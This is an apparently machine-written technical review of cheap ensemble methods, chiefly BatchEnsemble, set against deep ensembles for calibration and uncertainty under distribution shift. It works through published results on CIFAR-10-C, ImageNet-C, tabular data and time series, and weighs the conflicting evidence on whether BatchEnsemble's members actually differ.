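# Cheap ensembles under distribution shift: BatchEnsemble, MIMO, packed, multi-head and snapshot ensembles compared with deep ensembles

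## What does a deep ensemble gain under distribution shift, and how can a cheaper one be measured against it?

A neural network that classifies images assigns a probability to each class. When the test images come from the same source as the training images, these probabilities roughly indicate how often the network is right. Distribution shift is a mismatch between training and test data, for example when the test images come from another camera or hospital, or were taken on a foggy day. Accuracy then falls, and the network often still assigns high probabilities to wrong answers.

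Training several networks and averaging their predictions is an old technique. In a deep ensemble, these networks, called members, have the same design, but each is trained separately from its own random start. Five members need five times as much storage as one network, and five times as much compute to train and run. Cheap ensembles reduce these requirements by having members share weights, share one pass through a network, or come from a single training run. Judging these methods requires knowing what a deep ensemble gains, on which data and by which measure.

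### Corrupted images as a stand-in for shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) separates two kinds of shift. In the first, the inputs change but still belong to classes the model knows, so one can measure accuracy. In the second, the inputs belong to no known class, as when a network that sorts animals and vehicles receives a photograph of a house number, and one can only check whether its uncertainty rises. Much of the evidence on cheap ensembles concerns the first kind and relies heavily on two test sets, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C.

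Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption algorithms to the validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each algorithm imitates one kind of damage, such as sensor noise, defocus, motion blur, snow, frost, fog, low contrast, pixelation or JPEG compression. Each has five severity levels, so ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, all with the original labels. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, because the benchmarks are meant to measure how well a network handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

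Severity is a setting of the corrupting algorithm, from 1 to 5, and the same setting can be harder for one corruption than for another. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging. Ovadia and colleagues skip that step and report quartiles over all the corrupted variants.

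These test sets measure average performance over a fixed list of corruptions. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that estimates of robustness vary a lot with the corruptions a benchmark contains, and that robustness to one corruption can be correlated with robustness to another. The fifteen corruption types are therefore not necessarily independent tests.

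### The deep ensemble, and why its members must differ

The recipe that most later work copies comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Train M networks, each on the whole training set, and average their predicted probabilities:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_1(y\mid x)+p_2(y\mid x)+\dots+p_M(y\mid x)}{M}$$

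The members differ only in their random initial weights and the random order of their training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, as is standard with decision trees, but performance got worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They recommend M = 5 members by default.

Their main yardstick, and the main one here, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), computed over N test examples with correct answers y₁ to y_N:

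$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p(y_n\mid x_n)$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better, and a confident mistake raises it sharply. On uncorrupted ImageNet images, a single network had an NLL of 0.959 and an error rate of 22.2%. Five networks together reached 0.809 and 19.1%, and doubling the ensemble to ten improved these only slightly, to 0.789 and 18.7%.

The gain comes from disagreement between members. Suppose that, for one image, one member gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their NLLs are 0.105 and 2.303, an average of 1.204. The averaged prediction gives the right class 0.5, for an NLL of 0.693. If both members instead give 0.5, their average NLL and the NLL of the averaged prediction are both 0.693, so the second network doesn't improve the prediction.

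*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) gives the general rule, Jensen's inequality. For a strictly convex loss such as NLL, the loss of the averaged prediction never exceeds the members' average loss, and it is lower only if the predictions differ. For the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, this gap is exactly the variance of the members' predictions. An ensemble need not beat its best member, and in the example it does not. The inequality also gives no guarantee about accuracy, which is not a convex loss.

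### Measuring difference and calibration

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the most probable class is the right one. Two further measures describe how far the members differ. Disagreement counts the inputs on which two members predict different classes:

$$D(f_1,f_2)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f_1(x_n)\neq f_2(x_n)\right]$$

It is easy to read but coarse. Two members that give the same class 0.9 and 0.6 do not disagree at all by this count. A finer measure uses entropy, H, which is zero for a prediction that puts everything on one class and largest for one that spreads its probability evenly:

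$$\mathrm{EU}(x)=H\left[\bar p(y\mid x)\right]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\left[p_m(y\mid x)\right]$$

The entropy of the mean prediction minus the members' average entropy, also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the working measure of epistemic uncertainty, the part of the predictive uncertainty that shows as differences between members. With two classes, if two members give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average entropy is 0.325 and their mean has entropy 0.693, so the difference is 0.368. If both members give 0.5, the mean also has entropy 0.693, but the difference is zero. Total uncertainty is the same in both cases, and only the entropy difference shows that the members disagree in the first.

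Calibration is a separate matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence, the probability of its top class, is 0.8. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N predictions into S bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\right|$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions. Six have a confidence of 0.9 and three of those are right, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.4. The other four have a confidence of 0.6 and three of those are right, a difference of 0.15. Weighting each difference by its share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30.

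ECE is popular, but a useless model can score well on it. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, add that ECE is a biased estimate and that the bias may vary from model to model. It is better to read ECE alongside NLL than alone.

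### What the 2019 benchmark found

The study that made deep ensembles the standard to match under shift is that of Ovadia and colleagues. They trained networks of the ResNet family, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, and tested them on 80 distortions, 16 types at five severities. Their deep ensembles had ten members. Among the rivals were temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's output scores by one number fitted on undamaged validation data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and averages over many such predictions. The medians over the damaged variants were these:

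| Method | CIFAR-10, NLL | CIFAR-10, ECE | ImageNet, NLL | ImageNet, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 0.127 | 2.912 | 0.102 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.049 | 2.837 | 0.072 |
| Dropout | 0.771 | 0.034 | 3.046 | 0.043 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 0.653 | 0.037 | 2.446 | 0.032 |

The ensemble has the lowest NLL on both datasets and cuts the single network's ECE by roughly 70%. On CIFAR-10, dropout matches the ensemble's median ECE and temperature scaling comes close, but the ensemble has a clearer advantage when the shift does more damage. Its upper-quartile ECE on CIFAR-10 is 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout, 0.180 for temperature scaling and 0.288 for the single network.

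Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network, but neither accuracy nor calibration improved at medium to high shift. This suggests that the ensemble's advantage isn't due to size alone. When they varied the number of ensemble members, the results kept improving up to 50 members, but five were enough for most of the gain.

The ensemble was not always the best method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a method that learns a distribution over each weight performed better than the ensemble under rotation and translation. On advertising data from the firm Criteo, shifted by randomly reassigning categories, the ensemble lowered the median NLL from 0.788 to 0.552 but did not improve the median ECE (0.097 for the single model, 0.100 for the ensemble). Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once the shift was severe.

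### What later work confirmed and what it qualified

The gain in NLL and ECE on corrupted images has held up. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 only. A deep ensemble lowered the NLL from 2.545 to 1.682 and the ECE from 0.323 to 0.206. Accuracy rose only from 55.8% to 57.5%. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was higher on corrupted images (0.176) than on clean ones (0.037), as one would hope. Calibration was still poor, since an ECE of 0.206 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 20 percentage points.

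Results on digitally damaged photographs do not always carry over to natural shifts. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is a useful check because its eight tasks include mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains and wildlife photographs from different places. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than individual models, whichever calibration method was used with them, and this also held for classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models. The three models were drawn at random from a pool with several architectures, so these are not deep ensembles in the strict sense.

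Roschewitz and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Rahaman and Thiery, who reported in 2021 that deep ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members. Both findings can hold because the top probability of an average can never exceed the average of the members' top probabilities, so averaging either lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged. This helps correct members that are overconfident, as they tend to be under shift, but it can make an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident. Consistent with this, Roschewitz and colleagues found that temperature scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while scaling after averaging was usually better on ordinary test data.

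In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, ensembles of separately trained classifiers helped somewhat on heavily clouded images but still left a large error. Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE on these images (in one case it was 0.400 before and 0.403 after).

Abe and colleagues compared deep ensembles with well over a hundred single networks of many designs and found that an ensemble's performance on shifted data follows from its performance on ordinary data, by the same relationship that holds for single networks. For example, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly equal Brier scores on CIFAR-10, and again on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. An ensemble's members do differ more on shifted data, but only about as much as the rise in their individual uncertainty would predict. These results seem to conflict with those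 of Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the filters of a 20-layer network and saw no gain at higher shift. But Abe and colleagues looked for single networks that equalled the ensemble on ordinary data, and doubling the filters may not achieve that. The safest conclusion seems to be that a deep ensemble reliably improves on its own members under shift, and that a larger single network may do so too.

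### Three costs

Ovadia and colleagues called for research into methods that match the performance of deep ensembles under shift but use fewer resources. An ensemble multiplies the computation for training, the storage for weights and the computation for each prediction, and a method may reduce only one of these. Which reduction is most useful depends on what is scarce, such as training time in a laboratory or memory on a phone.

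| Method | Where the members come from | Training | Storage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | one shared set of weights | yes | yes | yes |
| MIMO | one network with several inputs and outputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Packed ensemble | divisions of one network's width | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-head ensemble | shared early layers, separate last layers | shared part | shared part | shared part |
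| Snapshot ensemble | one training run | yes | no | no |
| Distillation | one network that imitates a finished ensemble | no | yes | yes |

The entries are aims, and some are conditional. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) state in *BatchEnsemble* that their method takes almost no extra time to predict on hardware that can make full use of a large batch of inputs processed at once. The saving shrinks if the hardware has no spare capacity. It also depends on how much the members share. If m is the computation or storage needed for a whole network and d is that needed for its last layer, Ovadia and colleagues calculate that k full members need mk of each, while methods that vary only the last layer need m + d(k − 1) in computation. These methods add almost no computation, but two of them had median NLLs of 1.086 and 1.158 on corrupted CIFAR-10 in their benchmark, compared with 1.120 for the plain network.

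### The retained share

To compare methods across papers with different networks and datasets, one can ask what fraction of the deep ensemble's improvement a cheap ensemble keeps. For a measure L where lower is better, such as NLL or ECE, the retained share is

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{single}}-L_{\text{cheap}}}{L_{\text{single}}-L_{\text{deep}}}$$

A value of 1 means the cheap ensemble does as well as the deep ensemble, 0 means it does no better than a single network, and a negative value means it does worse than a single network. For accuracy, both differences change sign.

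A high retained share can correspond to only a few networks, because the first few members of a deep ensemble provide most of its gain. In the uncorrupted ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, two networks had an NLL of 0.867, a retained share of 61% measured against the ensemble of five. Three networks reached 82%. Ashukha and colleagues avoid this distortion with the deep ensemble equivalent, which is the number of independently trained networks that would match a given method. On ordinary test data, they found that many elaborate techniques matched only a handful of such networks while averaging dozens of predictions. Calculating their score requires results for deep ensembles of many sizes, so we can calculate only the retained share from a table that gives a single size.

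Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, is a useful reference point. Based on the medians of Ovadia and colleagues, it achieves about 53% of the deep ensemble's gain in NLL and 87% of its gain in ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10, and about 16% and 43% on ImageNet. These shares are rough because they are ratios of medians. A cheap ensemble that keeps half of the ECE gain on CIFAR-10-C has therefore not shown much. For a related reason, Ashukha and colleagues insist on comparing NLLs only after fitting every method's temperature, since the ranking can otherwise be arbitrary. The best temperature under shift is unknown in advance, so the nearest equivalent is to fit every method's temperature on uncorrupted data.

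The ratio also becomes unstable when the deep ensemble gains little. In the severity 5 results of Zamyatin and colleagues, accuracy is 55.8% for the single network, 57.5% for the deep ensemble, 54.7% for BatchEnsemble and 57.8% for dropout. Differences of one or two percentage points therefore produce retained shares of −65% for BatchEnsemble and 118% for dropout. Given the 95% intervals for the single network and the deep ensemble, the gain in the denominator could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.1 points. The retained shares on NLL, 22% for BatchEnsemble and 57% for dropout, are more trustworthy because the deep ensemble's gain there is large relative to the variation between runs.

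## How does BatchEnsemble build members from one weight matrix, and do those members differ?

Most of a network's storage goes to its weight matrices, and a deep ensemble of four networks stores four versions of each. BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores each matrix once and adds two short vectors per member. These vectors scale the shared weights up or down, or change their signs, to produce that member's matrix. In a wide network, each extra member therefore adds almost no storage. But averaging the members' predictions helps only if those predictions differ, and published results conflict on whether they do.

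### One matrix and two vectors per member

Suppose a layer has m inputs and n outputs, so that its weight matrix W has m rows and n columns. Member i has a vector rᵢ with m entries and a vector sᵢ with n entries. Its weights are

$$W_i=W\circ\left(r_i s_i^{\top}\right),\qquad (W_i)_{ab}=W_{ab}\,r_{i,a}\,s_{i,b}$$

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The matrix formed by rᵢ and sᵢ has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

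The computer never has to write out Wᵢ. For an input x, output b of the layer is

$$\sum_a (W_i)_{ab}\,x_a = s_{i,b}\sum_a W_{ab}\,(r_{i,a}\,x_a)$$

because the factor for the output is the same in every term of the sum and can move outside it. For the whole layer this gives

$$W_i^{\top}x=\left(W^{\top}(x\circ r_i)\right)\circ s_i$$

Each member rescales the layer's inputs by a vector r, multiplies them by the shared matrix W, and rescales the outputs by a vector s. For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let r = (1, −1) and s = (1, 2). The member's own matrix then has the rows (1, 4) and (−3, −8), and the input (1, 1) gives the output (−2, −4). The three steps give the same output, since rescaling the input gives (1, −1), multiplying by W gives (−2, −2), and rescaling the output gives (−2, −4).

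A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Each BatchEnsemble member adds 512 + 512 = 1,024 numbers, so four members need 266,240 in all. A deep ensemble of four networks needs 1,048,576 for the same layer. BatchEnsemble therefore stores about a quarter as much as the deep ensemble and 1.6% more than one network.

The overhead depends on the layer's width. For k members, an m by n layer needs k(m + n) parameters in addition to its mn weights, so ten members add 640 parameters to the 1,024 weights of a 32 by 32 layer. The overhead is smaller in a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, because one factor rescales a whole input or output channel. In the 18-layer ResNet of Zamyatin and colleagues, using four members increased the parameter count from 11.17 million to 11.22 million.

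### Running and training the members together

The rescaling form also lets all members run at once. Put the inputs into the rows of a matrix X, and put the vectors of the member that handles each input into the matching rows of R and S. One layer then computes

$$Y=\phi\left(\left((X\circ R)\,W\right)\circ S\right)$$

where φ is the layer's activation function. To predict, one repeats each test image once per member, runs the enlarged batch through the network in a single pass and averages the predictions for each image. The number of multiplications still grows with the number of members, which is why the method needs spare hardware capacity to save time.

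In training, each member has its own loss. The vectors of a member receive updates from that loss only, while the shared matrix receives the combined updates of all members. There are two ways to supply the training examples:

- **Split the batch.** Wen and colleagues divided each batch of 128 images among four members, so that each trained on 32. A step costs about as much as for one network, but each member gets only a quarter of the data in each epoch, or pass through the training set. They made up for this by training for 375 epochs, compared with 250 for the single network. Each member thus trained on as many images as in about 94 ordinary epochs, while the shared weights had all 375.
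- **Repeat the batch.** Zamyatin and colleagues gave every image to every member. Each member then trains on the full data, but the training time approaches that of a deep ensemble.

Splitting the batch also means that members train on different images at each step, which Wen and colleagues see as a benefit because it adds another source of difference between members.

The members differ mainly because their vectors start with different values. If all members started with the same vectors and trained on the same images, they would receive the same updates and stay identical. Wen and colleagues set each entry to +1 or −1 at random. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which they say follows the original implementation.

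These two choices start the members at quite different distances from each other. Cosine similarity measures this distance, and is 1 for two sets of weights that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. With random signs, two members have opposite signs in about half of their weights, and their expected similarity is 0. With normal entries of mean 1 and standard deviation σ, the expected similarity is about 1/(1 + σ²)², which gives 0.64 for σ = 0.5 and 0.98 for σ = 0.1.

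### The original results

Wen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images in 100 classes. Their network was a 32-layer ResNet with four times the usual number of filters, and the ensembles had four members. On ordinary test images they obtained these results:

| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, ECE (%) | CIFAR-100, ECE (%) |
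|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.31 | 78.32 | 3.27 | 9.28 |
| Dropout | 95.72 | 78.89 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| BatchEnsemble | 95.94 | 80.32 | 2.37 | 8.89 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.30 | 81.02 | 2.32 | 6.82 |

BatchEnsemble kept 64% of the ensemble's accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. It kept 95% of the calibration gain on CIFAR-10 but only 16% on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. Some of BatchEnsemble's accuracy gain may come from training 50% longer than the single network.

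Wen and colleagues also compared BatchEnsemble with four separate 14-layer networks, which together need about 10% more memory. These small networks reached 95.59% on CIFAR-10 and 79.09% on CIFAR-100, better than one large network but worse than BatchEnsemble.

The results for corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) were published as plots of accuracy and ECE without a table of values, so the retained share cannot be calculated. In the plots, BatchEnsemble and dropout have similar accuracy at every severity, but BatchEnsemble has better average calibration as severity rises. Combining BatchEnsemble with dropout came close to the deep ensemble.

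They then measured how far the members differ, using disagreement divided by the error rate. With all the training data, BatchEnsemble lay between dropout and the deep ensemble. With half of the data or less, it was about level with the deep ensemble. The accuracies follow the same pattern:

| Share of CIFAR-10 used for training | Single network (%) | BatchEnsemble (%) | Deep ensemble (%) | Retained share |
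|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.22 | 95.61 | 96.09 | 45% |
| 50% | 92.20 | 92.93 | 93.01 | 90% |
| 20% | 82.32 | 86.08 | 86.17 | 98% |
| 10% | 69.37 | 76.75 | 76.77 | 99.7% |

The first row repeats the comparison that gave 64% above, and the gap between 64% and 45% shows roughly how noisy the percentage is when the deep ensemble gains less than one point. The increase further down the table is too large to be this noise.

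Wen and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on few examples stays close to where it started, so members that start apart stay apart. They conclude from this that BatchEnsemble should benefit from overparameterisation (having many more weights than the data require), because adding weights resembles removing data. But they varied the amount of data and not the size of the network, so the claim about size is an extrapolation.

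### Members that hardly differ

Zamyatin and colleagues asked the question in the title of their paper, whether BatchEnsemble is a single model, and concluded that it behaves more like one than like an ensemble. They trained each method five times with different random seeds for 75 epochs on CIFAR-10, with four members or four dropout passes. The shifted results are for CIFAR-10-C at severity 5:

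| Method | Clean NLL | Shifted NLL | Shifted ECE | Clean epistemic uncertainty | Shifted epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.237 | 2.545 | 0.323 | – | – |
| Dropout | 0.210 | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| BatchEnsemble, kernel variant | 0.231 | 2.266 | 0.275 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.037 | 0.176 |

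Under shift, BatchEnsemble retains 22% of the deep ensemble's NLL gain and only 13% of its ECE gain. Even these shares may be overestimates, because the 95% interval for BatchEnsemble's shifted NLL (2.19 to 2.52) overlaps the single network's (2.40 to 2.69). Dropout, which adds no weights, retains 62% of the ECE gain.

So little remains because BatchEnsemble's four members make almost the same predictions under shift, where its epistemic uncertainty is less than 5% of the deep ensemble's. The gap was similar on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, with an epistemic uncertainty of 0.010 for BatchEnsemble and 0.277 for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble also distinguished these photographs from CIFAR-10 images better than a single network did, but BatchEnsemble did not.

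Ordinary BatchEnsemble only rescales whole channels in a convolutional layer, which is a weak change, so Zamyatin and colleagues tried a kernel variant that gives each member a separate rank-one pattern for every filter. Retained shares rose to 32% for NLL and 41% for ECE, but accuracy at severity 5 fell to 52.1%, below the single network's 55.8%. The variant also saves few parameters. A 3×3 filter has nine weights and each member adds six parameters, so four members need 9 + 24 = 33 parameters per filter, compared with 36 for four separate filters.

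Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small network without convolutions, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, on MNIST's handwritten digits. They tested it on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. BatchEnsemble's members almost never disagreed on any of the three sets, and the cosine similarity of their weights was close to 1. The members of a deep ensemble disagreed often, and their weights had low similarity.

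If the vectors in this test were initialized with a standard deviation of 0.5, as Zamyatin and colleagues describe for their experiments in general, the members began at a similarity of about 0.64, and training must have made them more similar. A review of uncertainty methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), attributes the result to the shared gradient overwhelming the small rank-one changes. That explanation fits the rise in similarity, but Zamyatin and colleagues did not measure gradients. The review also states the finding as a general fact about BatchEnsemble, although the evidence comes from two architectures and one way of initializing the vectors.

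### Does the shared matrix force the members to agree?

Zamyatin and colleagues support their experiments by observing that BatchEnsemble can reach only a measure-zero subset of the combinations of k weight matrices that a deep ensemble could reach. A combination picked at random has no chance of lying in that subset, just as a random point in a plane has no chance of lying on a given line.

The proof has two steps. First, divide one member's matrix by another's, entry by entry. The shared matrix cancels, and what is left has rank one:

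$$\frac{(W_1)_{ab}}{(W_2)_{ab}}=\frac{r_{1,a}}{r_{2,a}}\cdot\frac{s_{1,b}}{s_{2,b}}$$

BatchEnsemble therefore cannot produce two matrices whose elementwise ratio has a higher rank. Second, BatchEnsemble has mn + k(m + n) free parameters, while the deep ensemble has kmn. The first number is smaller for layers of any realistic size, so the weights BatchEnsemble can produce form a smooth, lower-dimensional set that has measure zero in the deep ensemble's weight space. For the 512 by 512 layer with four members, this set covers at most 266,240 of the 1,048,576 dimensions.

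The observation is correct, but it is little evidence that the members behave alike, because it holds for any method that saves parameters. If the members of a deep ensemble had a million weights each and had to share just one, the reachable combinations would have measure zero, but the members could differ practically as freely as before. The kernel variant is a less artificial example, with 33 free numbers per filter where a deep ensemble has 36. This barely restricts its members, yet their epistemic uncertainty under shift was 0.039, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble, so something other than a shortage of free parameters must have made them similar.

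The argument is also about weights, while an ensemble depends on its members' predictions. If a unit computes x₁ + x₂ with the shared weights, a member with r = (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂, a very different function, even though BatchEnsemble restricts the weights a member can have. Conversely, two networks can have very different weights and identical predictions, for instance if one is a copy of the other with its hidden units reordered. This is another reason to rely more on the disagreement on MNIST than on the cosine similarity.

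In the original BatchEnsemble paper, Wen and colleagues trained a network on one task, froze the shared weights, and then learned further tasks by training only new vectors and a new final layer for each. With CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks, accuracy was comparable to that of a method that adds new units for every task. With ImageNet divided into 100 tasks, the vectors and final layers added only 20% more parameters, and the method did better than retuning the network's normalisation layers with the same total number of parameters. The separate final layers contributed to these results, but members that share a matrix can evidently compute very different things when their training requires it. In an ensemble, however, all members train on the same task, and nothing in the loss rewards them for differing.

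*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula to build rank-1 Bayesian networks. These networks keep a single value for each shared weight but learn a probability distribution for each entry of r and s. A prediction averages over random draws from these distributions. If each entry has several distributions, one for each member, BatchEnsemble is the special case in which every distribution puts all its probability on a single value.

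On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the members of these networks disagreed more than BatchEnsemble's at the same or better accuracy. Dusenberry and colleagues also report better accuracy, likelihood and calibration than BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Since both methods use rank-one changes to a shared matrix, the rank-one form alone cannot determine how much the members differ. Dusenberry and colleagues cite earlier findings that training a commonly used network may require only a few hundred to a few thousand dimensions of its weight space, so a few thousand free parameters per member may be plenty.

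### Tables and time series

BatchEnsemble's most favourable results come from data other than images. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) compared it with deep ensembles, dropout and single networks on five tabular datasets and two time series. For the tabular data, the researchers used ten members, random-sign vectors and small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, and repeated each run with five seeds.

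They created the shift themselves. For each table, they found the two most influential numerical features and moved every row with a value in the top or bottom 2.5% of either feature from the training data to the test set. By their formula, these rows make up about half of the test set, so it mixes familiar and unfamiliar cases.

The effect was clearest on the California housing data, where the task is to predict prices. Blørstad and colleagues measured the root mean squared error on data scaled from 0 to 1. Without shift, the error was about 0.10 for all methods. With shift, it rose to about 0.54 for the single network and dropout, but only to about 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble.

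Under shift, however, BatchEnsemble's members differed less than the deep ensemble's. Epistemic uncertainty, which for a numerical prediction is the variance of the members' predictions, rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. The lower variance is not necessarily worse, because both methods were too uncertain on average, the deep ensemble by much more. Total predicted variance was 0.111 for BatchEnsemble and 0.417 for the deep ensemble, while an error of 0.18 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.03. A few extreme rows can dominate such averages, though, and the deep ensemble still had a slightly better NLL.

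On the other tables the differences were smaller. In the shifted test on Adult, a set of census records, BatchEnsemble had the best NLL, Brier score and ECE, even though its epistemic uncertainty was only 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the deep ensemble. On two other classification sets, BatchEnsemble had higher epistemic uncertainty than the deep ensemble, with 0.015 against 0.009 for breast cancer diagnosis and 0.026 against 0.017 for speech sounds. Its members clearly differ on these two sets, unlike on CIFAR-10. The shift hardly affected any method on the diabetes data, so we can learn little from that test.

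For time series, Blørstad and colleagues designed GRUBE, a BatchEnsemble version of the gated recurrent unit. Such a unit reads a series step by step and keeps a hidden state, a running summary of what it has read. Three weight matrices determine how much of the old state to keep, how much of it to use in forming a new one, and what the new one contains. GRUBE shares all three matrices among the members and gives each member its own vectors for each. The part that decides how much to keep, for example, is

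$$Z_t=\sigma\left(\left(\left([X_t,H_{t-1}]\circ R_z\right)W_z\right)\circ S_z+B_z\right)$$

where X_t is the current input, H_{t−1} holds the members' previous hidden states, B_z holds their biases and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. Each member carries its own hidden state forward, so small differences can build up over time.

Blørstad and colleagues tested GRUBE on monthly electricity production in the United States and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. They trained on the earlier part of each series and predicted five steps ahead in the later part. GRUBE had the lowest prediction error and NLL on both, though the deep ensemble's prediction error was only slightly higher. The test covers only two series, and both are short (397 months and 3,650 days).

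BatchEnsemble has also had its most practical success on tabular data. In *TabM*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024) combined it with simple fully connected networks and tested the result on 46 datasets, nine of which have some natural shift between training and test data. TabM, which has 32 members, performed better on average than other neural networks for tabular data. It also performed better than 32 members that shared no weights, and Gorishniy and colleagues think this is because sharing limits overfitting.

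Gorishniy and colleagues also examined TabM's members individually. The members overfitted, and even the best was no better than an ordinary network. Their average generalised much better, which is possible only if their errors differ. The study did not test uncertainty estimates, so it shows that members can differ usefully but not that they are well calibrated under shift.

In TabM, wider and deeper networks could make productive use of more members, but too many members made performance worse. This gives some support to Wen and colleagues' claim about overparameterisation, though in terms of performance rather than measured disagreement. The vector that rescales the network's first inputs mattered most. Removing it alone harmed performance, and a version with no other rescaling vectors worked slightly better than one that kept them all. The best version initialised the first vector with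 random signs and all later ones at 1.

Blørstad and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they needed BatchEnsemble in at least eight layers of a ten-layer network for good results. But they always removed it from the first layers, where TabM needs it, and kept it in the last ones.

### Why do the results conflict?

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of their disagreement with the 2020 paper to scale. They write that the earlier networks were wider and deeper and trained for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75, and that much of the reported gain therefore came from capacity.

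This explanation has two weaknesses. The 2020 paper compared BatchEnsemble with a single network of the same size, so capacity alone cannot explain the difference between them. Also, the earlier network was deeper but probably not larger. A standard 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR has 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three stages. With four times as many filters, it has about 7.4 million weights, fewer than the 11.17 million in the 18-layer ResNet of Zamyatin and colleagues. The training lengths did differ, but by the reasoning of Wen and colleagues, longer training should move the members further from their starting points and make them more alike.

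Blørstad and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks limit how much BatchEnsemble's members can differ, possibly because these networks already reuse each filter across the whole image. They concede that this does not explain the MNIST result, which came from a network without convolutions.

The share of parameters that belong to individual members may also matter. Blørstad and colleagues' single network for California has 1,410 parameters and their ten-member BatchEnsemble has 3,704, so more than 60% of the ensemble's parameters belong to individual members. In Zamyatin and colleagues' ResNet, the share is less than 1%. Success on small tabular datasets may therefore not carry over to large image networks.

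A direct comparison of starting values speaks against both of these explanations. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained BatchEnsemble with four members on CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network of about 2.7 million parameters, and changed only how the vectors start. The results on ordinary test images, with all members sharing one validation set, were these:

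| Method | Error (%) | NLL | ECE | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 11.0 | 0.440 | 0.058 | 0.007 |
| BatchEnsemble, normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 10.2 | 0.363 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| BatchEnsemble, random signs | 7.9 | 0.258 | 0.020 | 0.106 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.7 | 0.221 | 0.014 | 0.086 |

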